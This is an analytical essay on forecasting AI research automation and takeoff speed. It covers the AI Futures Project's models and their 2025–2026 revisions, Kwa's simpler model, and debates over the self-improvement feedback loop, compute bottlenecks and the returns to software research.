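The same forecasting group's estimate moved from well above the threshold for acceleration to somewhat below it in eight months. Lifland's uncertainty covers both positions, with the ratio below 1 in 38% of the model's runs and below 0.7 in 17%.

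Most of the change comes from m, the speed at which AI's research taste improves. The forecasters based the new estimate on how quickly AI had moved through the range of human ability on various measures. This is better than working backwards from a guess, but it uses other skills as a proxy for research taste, and the model then extends the result far beyond the human range. One reader of the project's post pointed out that an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would get about 50 times as much from each experiment, and doubted that anyone knows whether such a figure makes sense. A member of the project replied with a survey of 12 people whose answers fit the assumed curve reasonably well. But the survey covered only differences between human researchers, and the project member advised treating it with great caution.

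The same reader thought the model might understate the influence of the best human researchers. They set the direction for everyone else, so a simple average of researchers' taste may give them too little weight. The project had meant to try other ways of combining people's taste but ran out of time.

A takeoff can still be fast without a taste-only singularity, because the full model also includes growing compute and some further gains from coding. With Lifland's inputs, it gives a 26% chance that AI goes from automated coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance that it does so in under three. Lifland's own forecasts were higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy, all of which could increase the supply of compute. Companies with abundant AI labour might also switch to research that needs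 fewer experiments, which would speed up the takeoff further.

### Why the new forecast was five years later

With median inputs and accelerating time-horizon doublings, the old timeline model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new model predicted one in December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes the difference to four changes.

| Change | Approximate delay |
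|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for growth in the time horizon | 1 year |
| Less effect from AI assistance before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in compute and human labour | 1 year |
| Experiment compute as an input to research | 1 year |

The two-year item combines a conceptual mistake with estimates of early uplift that were too high. The old model assumed that if AI permanently doubled the pace of research work, software would permanently improve twice as fast. The forecasters had not noticed this assumption, which amounts to setting β to zero. With β at 0.315 and research effort otherwise growing steadily, a permanent doubling of effort eventually puts software about three doublings ahead of where it would have been, and growth then returns to its old rate.

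The interpolation that titotal had criticized made the uplift estimates too high. About half of the excess came from a bug and the rest from the project's choice of method. In the new model, early uplift depends on the share of coding tasks that AI can do, and the unautomated tasks keep uplift low until that share is large.

Leaving out experiment compute had a similar effect. When labour is the only input, doubling it doubles the research effort, no matter how few chips are available to test the extra ideas. In the old model, the leading company's compute and staff also grew faster than the project later thought likely.

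All four changes pushed the date back, and new evidence accounts for only a small part of the total delay. Of the year due to parameter estimates, 0.6 years came from slower growth in the 80% time horizon than the project had expected. Most of the remaining delay comes from considerations the forecasters could have included in April 2025. This makes the revision the best documented case of how much omitted assumptions can change a takeoff forecast, though the figures are the project's own round numbers and depend on which runs it compares. For example, the old model gave September 2028 when it assumed steady time-horizon doublings, which reduces the gap to three and a quarter years.

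### How much still depended on the time horizon

The new model uses the time horizon only to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder requires, but this estimate greatly affects the forecast date. The growth factor for time-horizon doublings is the length of each doubling relative to the last, assuming effective compute grows steadily. In the project's sensitivity analysis, changing this factor alone moved the automated coder's forecast arrival from 2028 to 2049.

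Kokotajlo's own inputs give a milder example. With them, the model predicts the automated coder in 2029 if doublings accelerate and in 2034 if they stay steady. If the steady doublings take about four months each, as they seemed to in the most recent data, the later date moves up to 2030. Data on past time horizons cannot easily show whether doublings are accelerating, since a recent speed-up may be the start of a steepening curve or a temporary effect of companies spending much more on reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Kokotajlo leaned towards the second explanation.

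The factor also affects how long the takeoff lasts, although the model doesn't link the two directly. One user found that AI took 2.7 years to go from automated coder to superintelligence with a factor of 0.9 and more than four years with a factor of 1. A developer of the model suspected that the takeoff took longer because it started later, when compute and staff grow more slowly in the model. To test this, the developer set the factor to 0.99, which put the automated coder in January 2040 and superintelligence in March 2044. Lengthening the current doubling time of the time horizon to 9.5 months instead gave December 2039 and February 2044. Both changes delayed the start by about the same amount, and both takeoffs lasted four years and two months.

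The forecasters also disagreed about how long a horizon an automated coder needs. Kokotajlo required three years at an 80% success rate, and Lifland required around 125 years. The gap is more than five doublings, which adds about two and a half years at a steady 5.5 months per doubling. The meaning of a horizon of several years is also unclear. One reader asked whether, over such a long project, the AI would need as much feedback from a manager as a human does, or less.

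### Revisions in 2026

The forecasts moved earlier again within months. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they raised to about 75% in July. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of the time horizon's current doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo had also lowered the required horizon from three years to one after seeing how well Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 performed.

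By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wanted to depend less on the time horizon. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* introduced two alternatives, coding uplift and revenue, and gave coding uplift the most weight. An uplift of 1 means AI gives coders no help, so they extrapolate the amount by which uplift exceeds 1. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coders twice as fast, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, a little over four doublings, which takes 21 months and gives a date of May 2028.

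Uncertainty about the starting uplift also matters a good deal. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value, because METR found a speed-up of that size in a study it thought was biased downwards. Starting from 1.04 would add nearly two years. But forecasters at least know roughly what uplift they are looking for, whereas the time horizons they thought necessary had ranged from one year to more than a century.

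The revenue method assumes that the leading AI company's revenue rises by a constant factor with each step in AI capability. Revenue has recently risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The forecasters then guess what revenue would correspond to an automated coder. The method leaves out other reasons for revenue to grow, such as a company devoting more of its compute to serving customers. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave almost the same date, but one person had chosen the inputs to all of them, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

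The August version also simulates the training runs that turn better software into a better model, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Another change had the opposite effect. After early results from a test of AI's research taste, Lifland raised his estimates of the rate at which AI's taste improves (from 2.1 to 2.3) and of the advantage of a top researcher over a median one (from 3.7 to 4). With the rest of the formula unchanged, his new estimates would lower the uplift ratio from 1.2 to about 1.07, and Brendan Halstead's estimates of 2.69 and 4.35 would lower it to about 0.92. The two colleagues' results therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold for a taste-only singularity, even though they use the same equations and much the same evidence.

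### The forecasts of November 2026

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Making employees 1.7 times as productive would have a much smaller effect, since progress normally speeds up by less than the increase in labour. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive in the group.

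All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Lifland's median had been about 2030. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will arrive before 2028. They reached these views by comparing several methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
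|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

The model gives the earliest date partly because it is the only one of these methods in which further automation keeps raising the pace. The runs that match the speed-up also tend to have AI that already has the research taste of a median human researcher. The forecast becomes later if the runs must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026. These dates show what the model's equations imply if its inputs were very inaccurate. They are less informative if the equations were wrong, and the forecasters could not establish whether the fault lay in the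 inputs or the equations.

The miss also bears on the five-year revision of 2025. The largest change in that revision reduced the effect of AI assistance before full coding automation, and METR's estimate suggests that this effect is now five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. The group corrected real mistakes in December 2025, since ideas do get harder to find and experiments do need compute. But the corrected model appears to have made early uplift too small, after the original had made it too large.

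Other commentators agree more readily with the direction of the update than with its size. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns against treating superintelligence that year as the baseline. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can handle in real research are much shorter than benchmarks suggest. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either METR's trend or AI 2027 would predict. This is strong evidence against reading benchmark horizons literally, but it weakens the November forecasts less because they rest mainly on the measured pace of progress.

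Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to two steps in the argument. The first step goes from AI that can do all AI research to AI that outperforms experts in every field. The AI Futures Model represents this as a continuation of the same progress, but sceptics expect progress to stall for lack of data from fields outside AI research, and METR's findings concern only AI research. The second step attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli thinks growth in experiment compute is a likely driver. If so, AI contributes less than the 1.7-fold speed-up suggests, the filtered runs overestimate its research taste, and their date of February 2027 is too early.

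## The view that progress speeds up without running away

If growth in compute explains much of the recent acceleration, as Tadepalli suspects, AI could keep improving very quickly without a self-sustaining feedback loop. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, built a forecast of this kind in February 2026. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* describes a model with eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model it draws on. Software doublings in Kwa's model take longer over time, yet in the median run AI can do 99% of AI research work by 2032.

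### Kwa's two equations

The first equation is the growth law with one change. In the notation used so far, it reads:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^(λα) × C^(λ(1−α)) × S^(1−β)

L is now human labour only, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. (Kwa writes each of the first two exponents as a single letter.) The second equation determines f:

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

C × S is effective compute, and E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks. σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. The parameter v sets how readily automation increases as AI becomes more capable. Going from 50% to 73% automation requires effective compute to grow by a factor of e^(1/v), which Kwa puts between 4.5 and 67.

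Dividing by 1 − f represents people moving to the work that AI can't do. Suppose 100 researchers cover 100 tasks and AI takes over 90 of them. All 100 researchers can then work on the other ten, so each of those tasks gets ten times as much labour. Kwa assumes that AI does its own tasks fast enough never to hold up the rest. The effective labour force then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − f), which is 2 at 50% automation, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. This is Amdahl's law from computer science, which says that the part of a program that can't be sped up limits the gain from speeding up everything else.

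Kwa made three deliberately conservative choices. First, extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage on another. The AI Futures Model allows a little of this substitution, so automating half the tasks multiplies coding labour by 2.8 in that model but only by 2 in Kwa's. Second, automation approaches 100% but never reaches it. Third, Kwa's model has no accelerating time horizon. Kwa considers the time horizon too poorly defined for this purpose and starts instead from software efficiency growing fivefold a year.

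In earlier work on growth theory, Aghion, Jones and Jones found that automating invention makes growth accelerate rapidly only if the automation is complete, as New Things Under the Sun's *What if we could automate invention?* (2022) explains. If people still do some sufficiently important tasks, growth can stay steady.

Kwa's model falls between these cases because the human share keeps shrinking. If people and compute stay fixed, then near full automation 1/(1 − f) grows in proportion to S^v, so the doubling ratio is 2^(β − λαv). This is the earlier ratio with an extra factor of v in the exponent, where v lies between 0.24 and 0.67. Within Kwa's ranges, λαv never exceeds 0.23 and β is never below 0.3, so every doubling takes longer than the last, about one and a half times as long at the midpoints.

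### Where the growth comes from

| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth in software efficiency, January 2026 | Fivefold a year |
| Share of research tasks AI could do, January 2026 (f) | 25% to 50% |
| Labour's share of the research input (α) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Returns to the combined research input (λ) | 0.8 to 1 |
| How quickly ideas get harder to find (β) | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human labour | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
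| Compute | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly, from 2-fold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058 |

Kwa calls these ranges educated guesses, taken from other models and from asking around. The exercise took about 15 hours. In most runs, by 2035, research output is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level and software is at least 1,000 times as efficient.

Automation contributes little of that growth in research output. Suppose the labour exponent (λα) is 0.2, close to the middle of Kwa's range. At 99% automation, each remaining task gets 100 times the labour, but research output rises only by a factor of 100^0.2, or about 2.5. Hiring on Kwa's schedule multiplies the human workforce by about 14 between the start of 2026 and the start of 2035, which adds a factor of 1.7. Compute grows roughly a thousandfold over the same period, which multiplies research output by about 126 if the compute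 exponent is 0.7. Together, the three factors multiply output by a little over 500, well inside Kwa's range for output growth. Without any new compute, automation and hiring would multiply it by about 4.

The date of 99% automation depends on the same inputs. At the start of 2026, effective compute was growing 13-fold a year on Kwa's figures (fivefold from software and 2.6-fold from compute). At the midpoint for 1/v, raising f from the middle of its starting range to 99% takes about a two-million-fold increase in effective compute. At 13-fold a year, this would take 5.7 years, until late 2031. The simulated median is a little later, as expected when compute growth slows after 2029 and software doublings lengthen. So a forecast of extremely capable AI in the early 2030s doesn't depend on a runaway loop, as long as companies can keep adding compute at something like this rate.

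Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. A stall would mean that growth in compute and staff falls off around 2030, nobody finds a better architecture, and companies run out of useful new things to spend resources on. Among the uncertain parameters, β and v shift the date most. A β of 0.9 still gives 2034, and the date moves past 2036 only if β is high and automation is slow.

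We can't use the model to judge whether a runaway loop will happen, because Kwa's modeling choices exclude one. The model also treats research taste and coding as a single skill. Kwa therefore offers it as a forecast of when AI will automate research, and accepts that superhuman research taste could make the later takeoff faster.

The model is hard to reconcile with the 1.7-fold speed-up that the AI Futures Project attributes to AI at Anthropic. With a labour exponent of 0.2, the 1/(1 − f) rule gives that speed-up only at 93% automation, which the model doesn't reach until about 2029 with Kwa's middle inputs. AI may help in ways the rule leaves out, such as improving the choice of experiments, or the 1.7 figure may include gains that came from compute. Kwa could not test the model on earlier data because AI automated very little research before 2025.

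### How strong the loop is now

In a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion, the futurist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam used AI companies' own data to estimate that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to do research autonomously one day, but he thinks diminishing returns would remain even then, and that a runaway loop would probably need a major conceptual breakthrough.

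Part of his evidence is how much help AI still needs. On research tasks at OpenAI that would take a person less than 15 minutes, models succeeded without human intervention 86% of the time. In Anthropic's data, AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of research and development tasks but completed none autonomously. Naam adds in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that OpenAI came to use 124 times as many tokens per researcher, while the number of experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If a power law connects the two, doubling the tokens yields about 7% more experiments.

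Cunningham and colleagues derive a threshold for judging the strength of the loop from such figures. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A 2.7-fold gain in software efficiency makes AI about 6.5 points more capable, and each point raises research productivity by some unknown amount. They assume that software improves in proportion to research effort, because both have recently been growing about threefold a year. The loop therefore sustains itself if 6.5 points of capability raise research productivity 2.7-fold, or about 15% per point.

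They then make a rough estimate of the unknown link. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had found no conclusive benefit from AI in engineering work. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold uplift. Spread over the 16 points, that is 9% per point, a little over half of what the loop needs.

If we replace the fourfold uplift with Naam's 1.6-fold rise in experiments, the shortfall becomes fivefold, the lower end of his range. We reconstructed this calculation from two sources, and it is not Naam's own. The rise in experiments may not cover the same months as the 16 points. The table extends the calculation to the upper end of his range. Percentages compound continuously, and the last column uses the same 1/(1 − x) form as Davidson's speed-up calculator, where x is the strength of the loop.

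| Rise in research productivity over 16 points | Rise per point | Strength of the loop | Strengthening needed | Effect on long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28-fold | 1.5% | 0.10 | 10-fold | 1.1 times as fast |
| 1.6-fold | 3% | 0.19 | 5-fold | 1.2 times as fast |
| 4-fold | 9% | 0.56 | 1.8-fold | 2.3 times as fast |
| 12-fold | 15% | 1 | None | Accelerates without limit |

The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic would fit a strength of about a half if AI caused all of the change, which sceptics doubt. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* relays the objection that spending on compute has grown even faster than capability, and Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* mentions a one-time jump and saturated benchmarks as other possible explanations.

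### How well the estimate holds up

The number of experiments is a doubtful measure of research productivity. It doesn't capture improvements in choosing which experiments to run, the skill that the AI Futures Project expects to determine the pace of progress. It also depends on how many chips each researcher has. If OpenAI's researchers were short of compute, even perfect AI assistance couldn't have raised the count much. But a shortage of compute would also weaken the feedback loop itself, so this objection to the measure doesn't support the case for an explosion.

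The fourfold uplift, by contrast, is very likely an overestimate, according to Cunningham and colleagues. They also point out that uplift on human tasks exceeds the gain in research output, because labour is only one input. If labour makes up 0.35 of the research input, the top of Kwa's range, making staff four times as productive raises research output 1.6-fold, the same as the rise in experiments at OpenAI. Naam's fivefold shortfall is therefore plausible even if the engineers' reports are accurate. At the bottom of Kwa's range, the shortfall would be about 15-fold.

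The link from research to software could change the answer in the other direction. The assumption that the two grow in proportion relies on an estimate that efficiency triples each year, but that estimate covers only pretraining. If efficiency instead grows tenfold a year, as estimated for the whole training process, each unit of research effort produces about twice as much software progress. The engineers' fourfold uplift would then put the loop's strength at 1.2, above the threshold, and Naam's fivefold shortfall would shrink to 2.5-fold. However, research effort may have grown more than threefold a year recently, which would lower the loop's strength again.

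Averaging over 16 points also hides any recent change. Early gains in capability probably did little for research, and Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point has been increasing. If the entire fourfold gain had come in the last nine points, the loop would already be at the threshold.

The paper therefore supports Naam's view that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but its estimate puts the loop much closer to that point than his does. Its authors don't rule out that acceleration could become self-sustaining in the near future. In a July note from METR (2026), two of them described their calibration as very loose and meant as a first draft. They had looked at several possible bottlenecks and did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

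Both estimates also leave out economic feedback loops. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more compute and data, and these improve AI further. The fuller condition in Cunningham and colleagues' paper adds the contributions of these loops to that of the software loop. A software loop at 0.56 would need only another 0.44 from them to reach the threshold of 1. The researchers have not yet estimated the economic loops, but expect them to be slower than the software loop.

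### Why an acceleration might fade

Naam expects adding more copies of AI to help less and less. Forethought assumes a power law, in which each doubling of the workforce multiplies the pace of research by the same factor. In the largest experiments with teams of AI agents, Naam finds returns that look logarithmic or worse, meaning each doubling adds at most a fixed amount.

This matters a lot at Forethought's median values. Under the power law, each doubling of the workforce makes research 1.23 times as fast, while each software doubling takes 1.19 times as much work as the one before. After ten doublings, the workforce is about a thousand times as large and research is 8 times as fast. The next software doubling takes 5.7 times as much work as the first, but at the faster pace it takes only 0.7 times as long. If each doubling of the workforce instead adds 0.23 of the original pace, research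 is only 3.3 times as fast after ten doublings, and the next software doubling takes 1.7 times as long as the first.

However, Naam's evidence concerns many copies of the same model working on one problem, whereas software progress also makes each copy smarter. He would like more evidence himself. Large teams can also succeed on hard problems. OpenAI, for example, ran around 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Naam accepts that more agents speed up work, but doubts that they will keep producing the conceptual breakthroughs a self-sustaining loop might need.

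An acceleration could also begin and then fade because AI is better at improving some parts of the software than others, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training consists of two necessary processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if that process eventually needs no compute, overall efficiency only doubles. Some components also have limited room to improve. If the low-level code that runs calculations on the chips is 50% efficient, it can improve at most twofold. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, which could produce rapid gains in coding or mathematics and slow gains in fields where results are harder to judge.

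Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, is more optimistic because of AI's progress in mathematics. Quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, he points out that in 2023 AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later it had solved a Millennium Prize problem. He thinks AI research has the same features that made this possible: AI can check its answers, practise thousands of times and combine ideas from neighbouring fields. If so, the effect of the last 16 points of capability on research is a poor guide to the effect of the next 16. Naam agrees that AI will become superhuman in fields where answers are easy to verify, but he and Patel disagree about whether those fields include the important parts of AI research.

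### Erdil and Barnett on experiments

In early 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made a more general argument in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. Earlier work at Epoch AI had suggested that a software-only explosion would be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input. Erdil and Barnett argue that it probably isn't, because research also needs data from experiments. Of the software fields they compare, AI has had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, both around three- to fourfold a year. They infer that experiments matter, but concede that this pattern can't show whether extra effort could replace experiments.

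Erdil and Barnett take a figure from US manufacturing, where one study put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.7. The growth law implicitly assumes an elasticity of 1. If the value is lower, fixed compute limits how fast research can go. Erdil and Barnett state that an elasticity of 0.7 would end any software-only explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold.

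They don't show how they got this result, but it can be checked with the growth law. With an elasticity below 1, α falls as labour grows, because each addition to the workforce helps less when compute is fixed. If α starts at 0.5, it falls to 0.27 by the time labour has grown tenfold. The returns to software research, r, fall in the same proportion. Doublings would still be getting shorter after a tenfold improvement only if r had started above 1.8, which is true of about 30% of the range Davidson and Houlden use. At their median of 1.2, acceleration ends after little more than one doubling.

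A sudden jump in the workforce makes an explosion harder to sustain. With an elasticity of 0.7, Davidson and Houlden's 900-fold increase in research labour would alone reduce α to 0.05, and each doubling would take longer than the last from the start unless r had been nearly 10 before the jump. Research would still be several times faster than before, but it would not keep accelerating. Erdil and Barnett's conclusion therefore holds over most of Forethought's range, provided that an elasticity estimated from factories applies to AI research.

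Davidson disputes that proviso in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He calculates that the manufacturing figure would limit AI software progress to about six times today's pace, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers, and he finds any limit below ten times implausible. He also objects that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a company can run more experiments on the same chips, at least for models of a given capability. If those smaller experiments are informative enough, the input that Erdil and Barnett treat as fixed would grow with the workforce.

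Erdil and Barnett admit that their evidence is of low quality and that AI research could be an unusual case with an elasticity of 1 or more. They expect AI to accelerate economic growth, perhaps to ten times its present rate or higher, but mainly by automating ordinary work throughout the economy, including chipmaking. Davidson put the chance of a large software explosion at 10% to 40%. He defined this as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. He wasn't sure that his view differed from Erdil and Barnett's.

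## How quickly software improvements get harder to find

Davidson and his critics both rely heavily on r, the returns to software research, to judge whether progress would keep accelerating. Researchers can't observe r directly, so they infer it from history by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. If efficiency has doubled every 9 months while the number of researchers has doubled every 13 months, r is 13/9, or about 1.4.

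The growth law justifies this division if both rates are steady, because the gain from extra input must then exactly offset the loss from harder problems. But data from a steady period can determine only the ratio λ/β, not λ or β separately, so they can suggest whether doublings will shorten but not how sharply.

Growth in compute complicates the estimate. Past researchers had more compute every year, and a ratio based on headcount alone credits them with progress that the compute made possible. Under steady growth, the law gives:

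g_S / g_L = r × [1 + ((1 − α) / α) × (g_C / g_L)]

Here g_S, g_L and g_C are the growth rates of software, labour and experiment compute. If α is 0.5 and compute grew as fast as labour, the historical ratio is twice the r that applies once compute stops growing.

### The 2024 study

Most later estimates start from a figure for image recognition. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) used Epoch AI's earlier finding that training efficiency in this field doubled every 9 months between 2012 and 2022. It measured research input by counting the people who published papers that the OpenAlex database labels as both computer vision and deep learning. Because the paper had only one average growth rate for efficiency, it used a Bayesian method, which starts with a range of plausible values and narrows it using data. The starting range for r had 90% of the probability between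 0.03 and 37.5. The single observation narrowed this to between 0.82 and 2.42, with a median of 1.44.

They also estimated r for four other kinds of software.

| Area | Growth in efficiency | r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition (training compute) | Doubled every 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (training data) | Doubled every 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
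| SAT solvers, which solve logic problems | Doubled every 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | Doubled every 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| The chess program Stockfish | 55% a year | 0.83 | About 0.58 to 1.07 |

A field can have a high r even if it progresses slowly. SAT solvers have the highest r, although they improved much more slowly than image recognisers, because the number of people working on them also grew slowly. The doubling time for SAT solvers is also little more than a rule of thumb. It combines one paper's conclusion that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware with the traditional two-year doubling time for hardware.

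Stockfish has by far the best data, with 255 measurements of its strength between 2013 and 2024 and a daily count of the tests its developers ran. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives this case the most weight and treats it as weak evidence against accelerating progress. Dividing the growth rates would have given an r of 2.4, nearly three times the figure from the full statistical model. The division assumes steady growth, but Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020 when its developers added a neural network. Nobody can check the image-recognition estimate for a similar error, because it uses a single average rate, which doesn't show whether growth was steady. But the research input for Stockfish is a count of tests instead of people, so its r may reflect the returns to experiments more than the returns to labour.

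In every field, the estimate of r depends on how research input is measured. In a young field, a narrow count of specialists usually grows faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base, which lowers the estimate of r. Erdil and colleagues put r at about 0.25 for the US economy, but they could not establish that the usual measure of research input affects productivity there. Their model fitted the data only slightly better than one in which research had no effect.

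### From 1.4 to 1.2

Davidson and Houlden's Forethought paper turns the image-recognition figure into an estimate for automated AI research through five adjustments.

| Adjustment | r afterwards | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.4 | The 2024 study |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 | Small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity |
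| Improvements after pretraining | 4 | Judgement |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 | Judgement |
| Hardware stays at a fixed scale | 1.7 | Comparison of two studies of image recognition |
| Returns worsen before full automation | 1.2 | Assumed distance to the limits of software |

The capability adjustment is the same conversion that shortened Forethought's software doubling time from 6 months to 3. Davidson and Houlden estimate that one doubling of training efficiency is worth 2 doublings in the number of AI copies. They give more weight to small machine-learning experiments, which suggest about 1.7, than to studies of human productivity, which suggest about 2.5.

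The image-recognition data leave out fine-tuning, prompting and the tools around a model, so the next step multiplies r by 1.45. There is good evidence that such techniques help. Eth and Davidson's Forethought paper cites an analysis in which single techniques often improved performance in a particular area as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and occasionally as much as a hundredfold increase would. But we can't infer from these gains how quickly new techniques become harder to find. Davidson and Houlden accept that returns might diminish steeply if the underlying model stayed the same.

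They then cut r by a quarter because experiment compute would no longer grow. They think a small cut is reasonable because the most informative experiments are about as large as the training runs of leading models. Those runs have grown with the supply of compute, so companies can't do many more such experiments than before. With their α of 0.5, the formula above gives a cut of a quarter only if useful experiment compute grew a third as fast as the number of researchers. If the two grew equally fast, the cut would be half, and r would end at 0.8.

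The fixed-scale adjustment is better supported. As hardware grew, researchers could find methods that worked only at scales nobody had tried before, and they would lose this source of easy improvements if hardware stopped growing. OpenAI measured progress towards a fixed level of performance, which largely excludes such gains, and found a doubling time of 16 months, compared with Epoch AI's 9. Davidson and Houlden therefore multiply r by 9/16. However, OpenAI's data end in 2019 and Epoch AI's in 2022, so some of the difference may not be due to scale.

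For the last step, they extend the simulation's straight-line decline in r back to the years before full automation and assume that software is about ten orders of magnitude from its limits. They expect about three orders of magnitude of progress by 2030, which lowers r by 30%. This step depends on a guess about the limits and on the date of full automation. If automation came two years earlier, after only two orders of magnitude, r would be about 1.4.

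### How much depends on the capability adjustment

Each step in effect multiplies r by some factor, so dropping the capability doubling halves the final value from 1.2 to 0.6. The chain then runs from 1.4 to 2, 1.5, 0.86 and finally 0.6, falling below 1 before the last adjustment. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, lowering r from 1.2 to 0.6 reduces the first year's progress from 4.4 years' worth to 1.5.

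Even a modest change to the factor matters. The machine-learning experiments, which Davidson and Houlden trust more, give a factor of 1.7 on their own, which puts r at 1.02, almost exactly on the threshold. The human studies alone would give 1.5. Some adjustment for capability is clearly right, since a smarter researcher can do work that no number of weaker ones could manage. But the evidence doesn't establish the size of the adjustment precisely enough to show whether r is above or below 1.

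Forethought separately estimates r counting only improvements that reduce the compute needed to run AI. This estimate again starts from an r of 1.4, then converts gains in training efficiency into gains in running efficiency. Training compute depends on both the size of the model and the amount of data, and developers are usually advised to increase the two together. A method that needs a quarter of the training compute might therefore produce a model half the size, which needs half as much compute to run. Davidson and Houlden assume that a fourfold gain in training efficiency gives a two- to fourfold gain in running efficiency, so they lower r to about 1. They then raise it to between 1 and 2 because companies have other ways to reduce the compute needed to run a model, such as removing unnecessary parameters or training a small model to imitate a large one.

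They conclude that r is fairly likely to exceed 1 even without gains in capability. But this estimate omits all three downward adjustments from the main chain, which would reduce the range to between 0.3 and 0.6. Some of these adjustments may be too large for running costs, which companies can often reduce without huge experiments, but r would stay above 1 only if most of the reduction were unwarranted. The efficiency-only estimate therefore supports an explosion much less strongly than its unadjusted range suggests.

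### Estimates from language models

Ryan Greenblatt estimated the returns from rough data on language models instead. Greenblatt initially put the chance of a software-only singularity at about 50%, meaning a software explosion that would raise effective compute more than 500-fold above its trend, equivalent to roughly five years of algorithmic progress.

Greenblatt estimated that training efficiency had grown three- to fourfold a year, while research hardware had grown fourfold and the workforce twofold after allowing for changes in quality. Greenblatt then discounted the doubled workforce for duplicated effort, treating it as the original staff working 1.6 times as fast. To weigh labour against compute, Greenblatt used guesses and some poll answers about how much researchers would slow down with a tenth of the compute. If they would work 2.5 times slower, compute gets a weight of 0.4, because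 10^0.4 is about 2.5, and labour gets the remaining 0.6. Total research input then grew each year by a factor of 4^0.4 × 1.6^0.6, or about 2.3.

Greenblatt acknowledged a mistake in the original calculation after a reader corrected it. If efficiency grew 3.5-fold a year, the returns to labour and compute together are ln 3.5 / ln 2.3, or 1.5. With compute fixed, only labour's share of 0.6 counts, so r is 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9. If efficiency grew fourfold, r would be 1.0. If cutting compute to a tenth made researchers 3 times slower instead of 2.5, r would be 0.7.

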